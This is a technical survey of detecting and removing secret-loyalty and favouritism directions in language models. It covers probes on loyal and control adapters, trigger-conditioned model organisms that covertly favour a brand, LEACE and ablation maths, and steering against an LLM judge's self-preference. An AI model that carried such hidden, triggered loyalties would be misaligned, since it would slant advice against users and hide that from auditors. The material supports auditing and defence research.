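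In both model families, 2vane found liking that did not vary with the stakes. This is plausible for a loyalty that came from 120 tokens, which may have taught the model little more than to prefer one name. Alternatively, models this small may be unable to weigh the amounts in the prompts. The favour could still be harmful, since a model that chose Arden every time, whatever the stakes, would also have a flat slope. An interaction contrast might find nothing in such a model, for the reason given above, and a direction for favourability would be a better target.

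2vane addresses the objection that a probe can tell any two fine-tuned models apart, so a perfect score may have nothing to do with loyalty. It replies that the two models' training data differ by only about 120 tokens, so nothing else could be causing the separation. That is right if the training runs were otherwise identical, but the probe may still be detecting something other than loyalty. Changing 120 tokens changes the weights slightly, which shifts the activations on every prompt, and a linear probe needs only a small, consistent shift to separate two models perfectly. Two models whose training data differed by 120 tokens about a favourite colour might also score 1.00. Training such a pair would show how much of the result depends on loyalty.

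The probe works on prompts that never mention the favoured party, so an auditor can use it to detect favouritism without knowing whom the model favours. This result is less encouraging for ablation, because a shift that is present on every prompt, whether about Arden, Belmont or the weather, cannot by itself determine which supplier the model recommends. The shift might still make the model more likely to favour Arden once Arden's name appears.

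A direction that 2vane found for one party did not work for another. The models may encode each loyalty separately, or each direction may be specific to one training run. A researcher could test this by training two models to favour the same party, each on differently worded data. If the direction found in one model represents loyalty to that party, it should also work in the other.

Another hackathon project, xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, provides models for studying transfer more widely. It contains ten pairs of loyal and control adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Four pairs concern nation-states, two concern corporations, two concern ideologies, one concerns a political leader and one concerns an executive at an AI company. Each loyal adapter slants the model's answers toward its beneficiary's position on one narrow topic.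 The slant appeared in 50 to 100 percent of tests in which its condition held. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen tests per adapter.

xero91 added the second corporation and the second ideology so that a probe could be tried on another party of the same kind. If a probe for one country works for other countries but not for corporations, it may be detecting something about countries. If it works for all ten parties, it might represent "the party I serve", which would be an excellent target for ablation. But all ten loyal adapters also learned to slant their answers without saying so, and a probe for undisclosed slant would transfer just as well. Control adapters that slant their answers toward no particular party would help tell these apart.

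### Model organisms may be too easy to read

Even if a direction represents loyalty in a model organism, it may be much easier to find than its counterpart in an ordinary model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding that difference back while the organism answered ordinary questions made it write text resembling its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista, a model that had learned a preference for cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

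They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91 percent of the organisms after sending at most five prompts to the models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39 percent, even with fifty prompts.

To find out what the trace does, Minder and colleagues replaced each organism's component along it with the original model's component. The organisms became worse at predicting their own training data. In two of the three models, they also became better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time.

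Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace, often substantially even when there was only a tenth as much ordinary text as narrow data. When the two amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models sometimes also learned the false facts less well, so the weaker trace may partly reflect weaker learning. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

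The two LoyalLens models share nearly all their training data, so a trace of the general subject should largely cancel out when the models are compared. A trace of the loyal answers would remain, and it would appear on unrelated prompts, as 2vane's separation does. The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured probably arose during broad training on many subjects, so easily finding a loyalty direction in a narrowly trained model gives little reason to expect one for Grok's partiality toward xAI.

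### Checking what the words alone reveal

A probe may also succeed because the prompt's wording alone is enough to predict the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines. These are always guessing the most common label and using a classifier given the words of the prompt but none of the model's activations. The paper attributes to the activations only the difference between the probe's best accuracy and that of the stronger baseline.

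A probe on a model's activations can perform only slightly better than a classifier based on word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two for detecting sycophantic answers. The word-count classifier's AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe's in Gemma-3-12B, and 0.03 to 0.08 below in Llama-3.1-8B. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that words alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For sentiment, words gave 0.83 and activations 0.97, because phrases such as "not bad" mean something different from their separate words.

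Favouritism toward a single entity is an extreme case. If every favoured example contains the name "Arden" and no other example does, a word classifier will be right every time, and no probe can beat it. Hiding the name would not help, because the favouritism depends on that cue. The researcher instead has to keep the text fixed and change the model's attitude, or train the probe on some favoured entities and test it on others. LoyalLens does this well because both models read the same prompts, so the words can't be used to tell which model is loyal. Gilg and colleagues kept their tasks fixed and changed the model's persona. This reversed their probe's relative scores for harmful and benign tasks, but not those of a text-encoding model.

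### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A researcher can also start from units smaller than a difference in means, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and ideally each feature stands for one thing.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features in Gemma 2 that separate entities the model knows from entities it does not. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown entities that do, and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. They did this separately for basketball players, films,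 cities and songs, and kept the features with the highest minimum score across the four types. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The features also affected behaviour. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly every question, and removing the feature's direction from the weights made the model decline far fewer questions about unknown entities. However, the steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and Che and Li later found that setting a feature of this kind to a value within its ordinary range at one token had almost no effect.

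A model may favour an entity because it is familiar rather than because it has special status. Familiarity may explain why the models in Chu and Hou's study always chose the real skincare brand over the invented ones. A direction computed as the difference in mean activations between the real and invented brands would include whatever the model uses to recognise a name. Removing that direction might end the favouritism by making the model treat the real brand as invented, and the model might then also be unable to recall facts about it. Control entities therefore need to be about as familiar to the model as the favoured one.

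The method that Ferrando and colleagues used could also help to find the features that represent special status. Their search works because they had many known entities of several types, whereas a model may favour only one firm. However, a line in the prompt can move GPT-4o's favour from one company to another, so a researcher could keep only the features that move with it. This would exclude features for OpenAI's name or fame, which would stay with OpenAI.

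Hiramatsu and colleagues split an existing mixed direction into components. They match each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples, subtract, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. When they did this for unsafe answers, some of the components related to refusing requests, and removing those from the overall vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The difference between Arden and Belmont might similarly split into components for the pump trade, fame and warmth toward Arden, which a researcher could ablate separately.

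Filtering the components could still remove those that represent special status. Hiramatsu and colleagues steer the model with each component on general instructions, have a judge model describe what changed, and discard components with no clear effect. A component that matters only when Arden is competing for an order might have no visible effect on general instructions, so the steering prompts would have to include some purchasing decisions.

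## What do directional ablation and LEACE do to the activations?

A researcher who has found a direction for Arden's special status can remove it in several ways. Some of these similar-looking edits move the activations much further than others, and with one common choice of direction, a new probe can still detect the status after the edit.

### Directional ablation

Directional ablation, in the form that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts an activation's component along a unit direction u:

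h ← h − (h·u)u

Directional ablation subtracts (h·u)u from the activation h, where u is a unit vector, leaving nothing along u. Suppose h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection h·u is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Both coordinates change because u has a nonzero component along each.

Nothing in the formula refers to Arden, so the edit applies to every activation in the same way. Two activations that differ only along u become identical.

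The researcher also has to choose which layers and tokens to edit. If the researcher edits only one layer, later layers can write the removed component back into the residual stream. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer language model and removed it at every layer. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) also applies ablation at every layer and token position.

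A permanent change to the weights can do the same job. Each layer writes to the stream by multiplying some internal vector a by a weight matrix W. Ablating the result gives Wa − u(uᵀWa), so the researcher can change the matrix once instead:

W ← W − u(uᵀW)

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which uses ablation to delete a model's knowledge of a concept, writes this as W − (Wu)uᵀ, with the matrices transposed. To keep u out of the residual stream, the researcher has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, and remove u from any constant vectors that the layers add. The stream is the sum of these contributions, so if none of them has a component along u, the stream has none either. The edited model then behaves as if the ablation were running at every layer and token, but the researcher can no longer restrict the edit to chosen tokens.

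Any error in the estimate of u limits what the edit can remove. *From Behavior to Mechanism* estimated its direction on each half of the data, and the estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is close agreement in a space with thousands of dimensions. But if the true difference lay along one estimate and the researcher removed the other, 57 percent of the difference's length would remain (√(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.57).

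### Setting the component to a neutral value

Ablation sets the component along u to zero, which may be an unusual value for it. Suppose the projection onto u averages 12 for Arden and 10 for other suppliers. Ablation then moves every activation by about 11 units to remove a difference of 2, and later layers receive a value that may never have occurred in training.

Affine editing sets the component to a chosen value b instead:

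h ← h − (h·u − b)u

The midpoint that Karvonen and Marks used is:

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the groups' average activations. In the example, b is 11, so a typical activation moves by only about 1. Karvonen and Marks chose this method partly because setting the components to zero in early trials left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

Both edits remove the same information. Their results differ by the vector bu, which is the same for every activation, so a probe can't use it to distinguish Arden from Belmont. The choice of b affects only how well the later layers work on the edited activations.

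Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender together, subtracting both corrections from the original activation. This sets both components exactly to their targets only if the two directions are perpendicular. If their cosine similarity were 0.3, a correction of 1 unit for gender would also shift the race component by 0.3 units. The same problem would arise if a researcher removed overlapping directions for Arden's fame and Arden's special status in one step. Replacing the two directions with a perpendicular pair that spans the same plane avoids it.

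### Removing one probe after another

An older method starts from a probe. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the property and remove the direction of its weights. They then train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until new classifiers can no longer predict the property. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. If the classifiers' weights, scaled to length one, are w₀, w₁, …, w_m, the whole edit is a product of ablations:

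P = (I − w_m w_mᵀ) … (I − w₁w₁ᵀ)(I − w₀w₀ᵀ)

Researchers repeat the projection step because a new classifier can often recover the property after one projection, and erasing it can take many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used INLP on five language models to erase information about whether an answer was correct. After 32 rounds, classifiers still had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. Removing the first direction had lowered GPT-2's score on the training data only from 1.00 to 0.94.

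Each round of INLP also deletes part of the space. In the paper that introduced *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues tried to erase part of speech, a label with 18 values such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the label better than by always guessing the most common value. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and left no linear information about the label.

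### When no linear probe can succeed

LEACE rests on a theorem about when linear prediction is impossible. Let X be an activation and Z its label, such as "favoured" or "control". A linear predictor computes b + Wx from an activation x. Belrose and colleagues proved that no such predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation:

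E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

Linear predictors can do no better than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class's average activation, so if those averages are equal, its average output is the same for every class. For a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, replacing the varied predictions within a class with their average never increases the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). The constant guess b + W·E[X] therefore does at least as well as the predictor. If the averages differ, a predictor can start from the best constant guess and lower the cross-entropy loss by shifting its output slightly towards one class for activations on that class's side.

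The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. For example, a component could equal −1 for Arden two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, and 1 for Belmont two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Its mean is zero for both suppliers, yet a cutoff at zero identifies the supplier correctly two thirds of the time.

### Deriving the LEACE edit

For a label with two values, let δ be the difference between the two class averages. An affine edit r(x) = Px + c makes the averages equal if and only if Pδ = 0. One of the many edits that satisfy this condition is directional ablation with u along δ. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, and used it to remove gender from word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer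 of the words' nearest neighbours.

LEACE is the edit that satisfies the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. Its derivation starts from a score:

s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. s is the least-squares linear probe for the label, apart from scale and an added constant. Any other weighted sum of the coordinates, vᵀx, is uncorrelated with the label exactly when vᵀδ = 0. Its covariance with s is vᵀΣΣ⁻¹δ = vᵀδ, so it is uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with s.

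The problem is now an ordinary regression. To make a coordinate uncorrelated with s while changing it as little as possible, we subtract the part of it that s predicts. The covariance of x with s is δ, and the variance of s is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which gives the edit:

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This makes the smallest possible change to each coordinate separately, so the total is also smallest, however we weight the coordinates against each other.

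LEACE measures the property along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that a good probe uses, and subtracts along δ, the direction in which the class averages differ. Directional ablation uses one direction for both steps.

For more than two classes, Belrose and colleagues give the general form:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

In this formula, W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the part of the whitened space that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With k classes, the edit removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so erasing information about 18 parts of speech removes only 17.

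### A worked example

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. The second holds the price in a quote. The first holds the price plus the supplier's status, along with some noise. Status is ½ for Arden and −½ for other suppliers, and half of the quotes come from Arden. Price is unrelated to status, and we measure it so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With noise of variance ¾, the variance of the first coordinate is 1 + ¼ + ¾ = 2, and:

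Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], δ = (1, 0), μ = (0, 0)

Ablation along δ turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of x₁², which is 2.

For LEACE, Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1), so the score is x₁ − x₂ and the denominator δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 1. The edit therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, giving (x₂, x₂). Its mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

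Both edits give Arden and the other suppliers the same average activation, (0, 0), so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess at telling them apart. But LEACE leaves the price in the first coordinate. If a later layer reads prices from there, it can still do so after LEACE, but not after ablation, because the coordinate is then zero for every quote.

### Why removing the probe's direction fails

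Now suppose the researcher trains the best linear probe and removes its direction, (1, −1). The probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first because this cancels the price and leaves status and noise. Scaled to length one, the direction is (1, −1)/√2, and ablation gives:

((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

The old probe now computes zero for every activation, but a new probe that adds the two coordinates can still detect Arden's status. This is because the edit changed the difference between the class averages from (1, 0) to (½, ½) without removing it. The new probe detects the status less well than the old one did, because the price also affects its output. The best linear probe explained 25 percent of the variance in the label before the edit and explains 5 percent after it.

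| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Remaining difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate δ | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Ablate the probe direction | both coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | (½, ½) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) |

The last row shows why INLP is so destructive. After the first round, every activation lies along (1, 1), so the second probe must point that way too. Removing that direction deletes everything left in the activations, including the price.

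Ablating a unit direction w changes the difference in averages from δ to δ − (δ·w)w, which is zero only if w lies along δ. The probe direction Σ⁻¹δ lies along δ only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In a stream whose coordinates carry overlapping information, the two directions usually differ, so ablating the probe direction leaves part of the difference in averages.

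A good probe direction is therefore usually the wrong direction to ablate. If a researcher trained a probe like the one Gilg and colleagues built for task preferences, removed its direction and found that the model still favoured Arden, the researcher would learn little about whether the model uses Arden's status, because the status would still be linearly readable at the same layer and token. This can happen without a backup copy, unlike in Jiang's (y, y) example, where the fact is stored twice. In the worked example, the model writes the status into only one coordinate, and the status survives because the probe direction differs from the mean-difference direction.

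Karvonen and Marks used a third direction. They divide each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, then scale the result to length one. If the mean difference were (1, 1) and the standard deviations were 1 and 2, the direction would lie along (2, 1). Removing it would leave a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), about a third of the original length, so a linear probe might still detect race or gender after their edit. They were testing whether the hiring decisions changed, which may not require complete erasure.

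It also helps to check which formula a study used, because the method's name may not make that clear. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) calls its method "LEACE-style", but explains that it leaves out the covariance of the activations and uses an orthogonal projection. In the worked example, that method would give (0, x₂), whereas LEACE gives (x₂, x₂). It would still erase the linear information, but the mean squared change to the activations would be twice as large as with LEACE.

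### Applying LEACE at every layer

LEACE guarantees erasure only for the activations it is fitted to. The next layer can recompute the property from whatever remains, so Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer.

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE one layer at a time. It starts at the first layer, fits LEACE there and edits the activations. It then passes the edited activations through the layer, fits the next edit to the result, and continues to the end of the model. If a researcher instead fitted every edit to the unmodified model and then applied them all together, the first edit would change the second layer's input, and the second edit would no longer match its data.

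LEACE can also lengthen an activation, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the worked example it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Over the data used for fitting, the edit reduces the average squared distance from the mean, but individual activations can still grow. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed some models, activations at certain layers grew until the models produced invalid numbers. They solved this by blending LEACE's matrix P with the orthogonal projection Q₀ that removes the same differences in averages:

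P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q₀

Both matrices turn δ into zero, so every blend of them does too, and the erasure remains exact. The blend causes a larger mean squared change in the activations than pure LEACE, but never a larger one than the orthogonal projection.

A researcher can also build LEACE into the weights. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) does this for about ten layers in the upper part of Llama models, multiplying the output matrix of each feed-forward (MLP) layer by a LEACE projection. The paper treats each feed-forward layer as a least-squares map from its inputs to its outputs. If that is accurate, the projection removes the unwanted correlation with the smallest possible change to the layer's output.

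### Choosing the labels

LEACE erases linear information about whatever the labels mark, so a researcher needs labelled activations and has to choose the labels carefully. If the labels are "Arden" and "not Arden", and the researcher fits LEACE at the token where the supplier's name appears, the edit removes all linear information about whether the supplier is Arden, which the assistant needs for its task. A label for special status has to vary while the name stays the same. For example, it could mark whether the prompt says that the company built the model.

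Individual tokens are also hard to label. Karvonen and Marks point out that LEACE and earlier erasure methods were designed mainly for models that summarise a text in one vector, and that labels for every token are often unavailable in a modern language model. A supplier's name is easy to label, but the final token of a purchasing prompt comes after both quotes, so neither "Arden" nor "Belmont" is the right label there.

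Some studies average the activations over all tokens and label the average, so LEACE's guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose each supplier has two tokens, and the status component is +1 and −1 at Arden's tokens and zero at both of Belmont's. Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but the component still separates the suppliers perfectly at each token.

LEACE also works for labels that vary continuously. It then guarantees that no linear regression on the edited activations can predict the label with lower squared error than a constant. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies linear erasure to one such label, how widely a galaxy's light spreads. A researcher studying favouritism could use the size of the model's preference for each supplier as the label, although the edit might then also remove information about which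 suppliers deserve preference.

Limisiewicz and colleagues studied how to erase one signal from a language model while keeping a related one, so that the model stops associating "salesperson" with being male but still associates "king" with it. They proved that LEACE leaves the wanted signal untouched if the two signals are independent given the activation, and if they correlate with the activations through subspaces at right angles. They consider the first condition unlikely to hold in a real model, so in practice they compare how strongly each dimension correlates with each signal and remove dimensions based on a threshold chosen by experiment. In Llama 2 13B, this roughly halved the effect of stereotypes on the model's choice of pronouns, but it also reduced the effect of factual gender by about a third. Removing undeserved favour towards Arden while keeping an accurate assessment of its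 pumps would be difficult for the same reason.

### What the absence of an entity means

Erasure is easiest to interpret when the property can be absent. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested methods for explaining how much a concept influences a model's predictions, using three sets of synthetic texts: patients' descriptions of symptoms, job applications, and interviews with nurses about their work. They applied LEACE only to the first set, because a patient can lack a headache. They considered erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation, since changing either means replacing one value with another.

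Even for symptoms, LEACE gave poor estimates. Toker and colleagues regenerated each text with one symptom changed and measured how the model's prediction moved. They then checked how often each method could tell which of two changes had the larger effect. LEACE was right 46 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. The best method, which looks up similar texts that have the other value of the symptom, was right 75 percent of the time. One reason may be that LEACE moves the activations for patients with and without a headache to a common average, rather than to where they would be without the headache. The model may never have produced activations like that average on real texts.

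Every quote comes from some supplier, so a supplier's identity has no natural "absent" state. Erasing "Arden" would produce activations somewhere between Arden's and those of the other suppliers in the data, so the result would depend on which suppliers the researcher had included. Special status may be easier to erase, since most suppliers presumably lack it. The researcher could use affine editing to set the component for special status to the ordinary suppliers' average instead of the midpoint, which would move Arden's activations and hardly change the others.

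### Information that is not linear

LEACE guards only against linear predictors. Suppose a component is +1 or −1 equally often for Arden and always 0 for other suppliers. All the averages are zero, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. The nonlinear MLP in a later layer could still detect Arden perfectly by responding to both +1 and −1.

Squaring the component would reveal the difference, because the two groups have different variances. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended LEACE to remove such information. Their method, QLEACE, gives every class the same average and the same covariance. For a single coordinate it amounts to shifting and rescaling each class:

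x ← m̄ + (σ̄/σ_i)(x − m_i)

Here m_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of class i, and m̄ and σ̄ are their averages across the classes. The formula differs between classes, so the researcher has to know an activation's class before editing it.

The edit can also add information about the class. Quirke and Belrose applied it to labelled images and trained new classifiers on the results. Pixel values originally run from 0 to 255 in every class, but after the edit each class covers a different range, which a network can learn to recognise. Simple networks learned more slowly from the edited images, as intended. Swin and ConvNeXt, which are more advanced designs, also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their errors fell sharply, and they finished with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images.

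Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. They also tried a version that applies the same projection to every class, which can't add class information but leaves some of the quadratic information in place. They advise caution with all of these methods. Their experiments did not involve a language model, so it is unclear whether editing a running model this way would also backfire.

Other methods try to remove all information about a property. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection until the whole distribution of activations looks the same for each class. Their measure of similarity does not force the class averages to match exactly, so in one version they first apply an orthogonal form of LEACE. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer makes the property harder to recover but discards more of the other information.

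Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation x into a code z and another to rebuild x from z and the label c. The training minimises:

L = (average squared error in rebuilding x) + λ · (dependence between z and c)

The rebuilding network receives the label separately, so the code does not have to contain it. Simai and colleagues proved that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code keeps everything except the erased property. The proof assumes that the property is independent of the rest of the content, and training a real network does not guarantee either perfect rebuilding or a code that is independent of the label. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can erase nonlinear information in general without damaging the rest, since an activation could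 in principle hold the information in encrypted form.

Researchers mostly judge nonlinear methods with two classifiers. One tries to recover the erased property, which measures leakage, and the other performs a task that should still be possible after erasure. Simai and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. When gender could be recovered with about 56 percent accuracy, roughly chance, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with 61 percent for the best earlier method. *MANCE* (2026) takes similar measurements on paired chatbot answers. It erases information about safety and checks whether a classifier can still predict which answer is more helpful.

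Good scores on both measurements show that the edited vectors contain the right information, but not that a language model could continue its computation from them. A model's later layers are trained on activations in the original format, and the code z may have a different one. Simai and colleagues did test generated text, using Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test they used their networks to steer the model away from toxic language. They kept the model's original activations and added only the difference between the two rebuilt versions.

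## Does favouritism fall when the direction is removed?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes the direction for a favoured entity's special status and then measures the favouritism gap again. Some related experiments removed a different kind of information, such as a job applicant's race, and others steered a preference instead of removing its direction. The clearest success is in hiring, where the gap usually fell below 1 percentage point. Results for political leaning and for judgements of good and bad are mixed.

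### Models that are ready for the test

Models suitable for testing this already exist. 2vane found a direction that separates a loyal model from its control but did not remove it, and xero91 built ten adapters, each with its own loyalty, for testing probes. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, by ShayanShamsi, provides some models that covertly favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi and others with the opposite preference. They were made by freezing a small set of weights that brings out the preference, training a second set underneath it, and merging the result into the model. The broad versions favour their brand whenever a relevant topic comes up, while the narrow ones do so only after a trigger puts them into a particular internal state.

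A clean test would use two models, one that favours Coca-Cola and one that favours Pepsi. If a direction carries only the favouritism toward Coca-Cola, removing it should eliminate the first model's preference and leave the second's unchanged. If removing it eliminates both preferences, the direction probably carries something both models depend on, such as the ability to tell the brands apart.

Georg and Jonas (2026), in *One-Sided Gates*, warn that tests can miss a conditional loyalty if they cover only one side of its condition. An ablation that ended the favouritism only on the tested side would look like a success. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes measuring how well existing defences work against models with such loyalties.

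### Choosing between named products and websites

A model's default choice between programming libraries is close to a brand preference, because libraries are named products. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) studied five choices of language or library, including PyTorch versus TensorFlow and NumPy versus CuPy. When the prompt named neither option, three open models consistently used common options such as Python and NumPy and rarely used CuPy or Boost.

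For each choice, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between prompts for one option and prompts for the other. They then added this difference at a single layer while the model answered neutral prompts. In CodeGemma-7B, this often almost completely determined which option the model chose. Steering frequently worked even when the prompt asked for the other option, although it was harder to make the model use rare libraries, and strong steering made the code repetitive or incomplete.

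These results suggest that the directions are enough to change the model's choice, but Rahman and colleagues did not remove them. The directions come from prompts that specify an option, so they may represent a request for PyTorch rather than the model's habit of choosing PyTorch when the prompt doesn't request it. Removing such a direction could make the model worse at following requests without changing the habit.

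A simpler way to remove an entity's influence is to delete its name from the prompt. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, did this with 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three categories. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com.

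The preference could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, models typically selected the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the sites were swapped, the figure was 2 percent.

Song and colleagues then hid the web addresses and masked the sites' names in the text. This weakened the preference, and restoring the information strengthened it again. Labelling the same item with a favoured site instead of a disfavoured one made it more likely to be chosen in every model and domain. The name therefore affects the choice by itself, and any preference that remains when the name is hidden must come from other differences between the items.

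Hiding the name also gives a benchmark for ablation. In the pump example, hiding the name would bring the gap to zero, because the researcher swaps the specifications and nothing else distinguishes Arden from Belmont. If removing the Arden direction narrows the gap from 24 points to 15, it has removed 9 of the 24 points that the name contributes.

Models may favour a website partly because they use the source to estimate quality. When Song and colleagues supplied information that a listing lacked, the models relied less on its source. They also found that preference training can teach a model to favour a site if the better item in the training pairs comes from that site more often than from others. Neither result requires the model to act for the site's benefit.

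### Models that prefer their own writing

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and the judge may favour its own answers, which makes the model itself the favoured entity. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used steering, so their results show the effect of adding a vector, not of removing a direction.

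Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarised the same 1,000 news articles, and Llama then judged which summary of each article was better. The bias is the average of P(own) − P(other), the probability that Llama picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks GPT-3.5's. A judge that picked its own summary 70 percent of the time would have a bias of 0.4. Llama may sometimes be right to prefer its own summary, and this measure doesn't separate those cases from favouritism.

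Barzdukas and colleagues therefore used three "gold judges" from other model families: Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their majority vote decided which summary was better. When Llama chose its own summary, the choice counted as justified if the gold judges agreed and unjustified if they preferred GPT-3.5's. In the remaining cases, Llama and the gold judges both preferred GPT-3.5's summary. All the judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed the answer. They also checked 283 of the gold judges' decisions by hand.

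They made one kind of steering vector by subtracting the average activation for unbiased choices from the activations for biased ones. They made the other by optimising a vector to make the unbiased answer likely and the biased one unlikely. They built each kind twice, once with prompts that told Llama which summary was its own and once with prompts that did not. For comparison, they tried a written reminder about the bias and fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

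An ideal correction would change every unjustified choice and no others. The actual rates at which Llama's decisions flipped were:

| Intervention | Own summary, unjustified | Own summary, justified | GPT-3.5's summary, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reminder | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Preference fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
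| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Three of the four vectors flipped 97 percent of the unjustified choices, about twice as many as fine-tuning did. But the contrastive vectors also flipped 87 to 93 percent of the justified ones. They made Llama reject its own summary almost regardless of which summary was better.

Suppose there are 100 cases of each kind, and the gold judges prefer Llama's own summary in 100 of the 300. Before steering, Llama picks its own summary 200 times and agrees with the gold judges in 200 cases. With the contrastive vector for hidden authorship, it picks its own only 39 times (3 + 13 + 23) and agrees with them in 187 cases. Steering has turned Llama's bias toward its own summaries into a bias against them and made its judging slightly worse.

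The favouritism gap can be near zero even when many decisions are wrong. With the optimised vector for hidden authorship, Llama picks its own summary 106 times, close to the gold judges' 100, but it agrees with them in only 200 cases because the vector replaced old mistakes with an equal number of new ones. Fine-tuning leaves more favouritism, with Llama choosing its own summary 148 times, but raises agreement to 230 cases.

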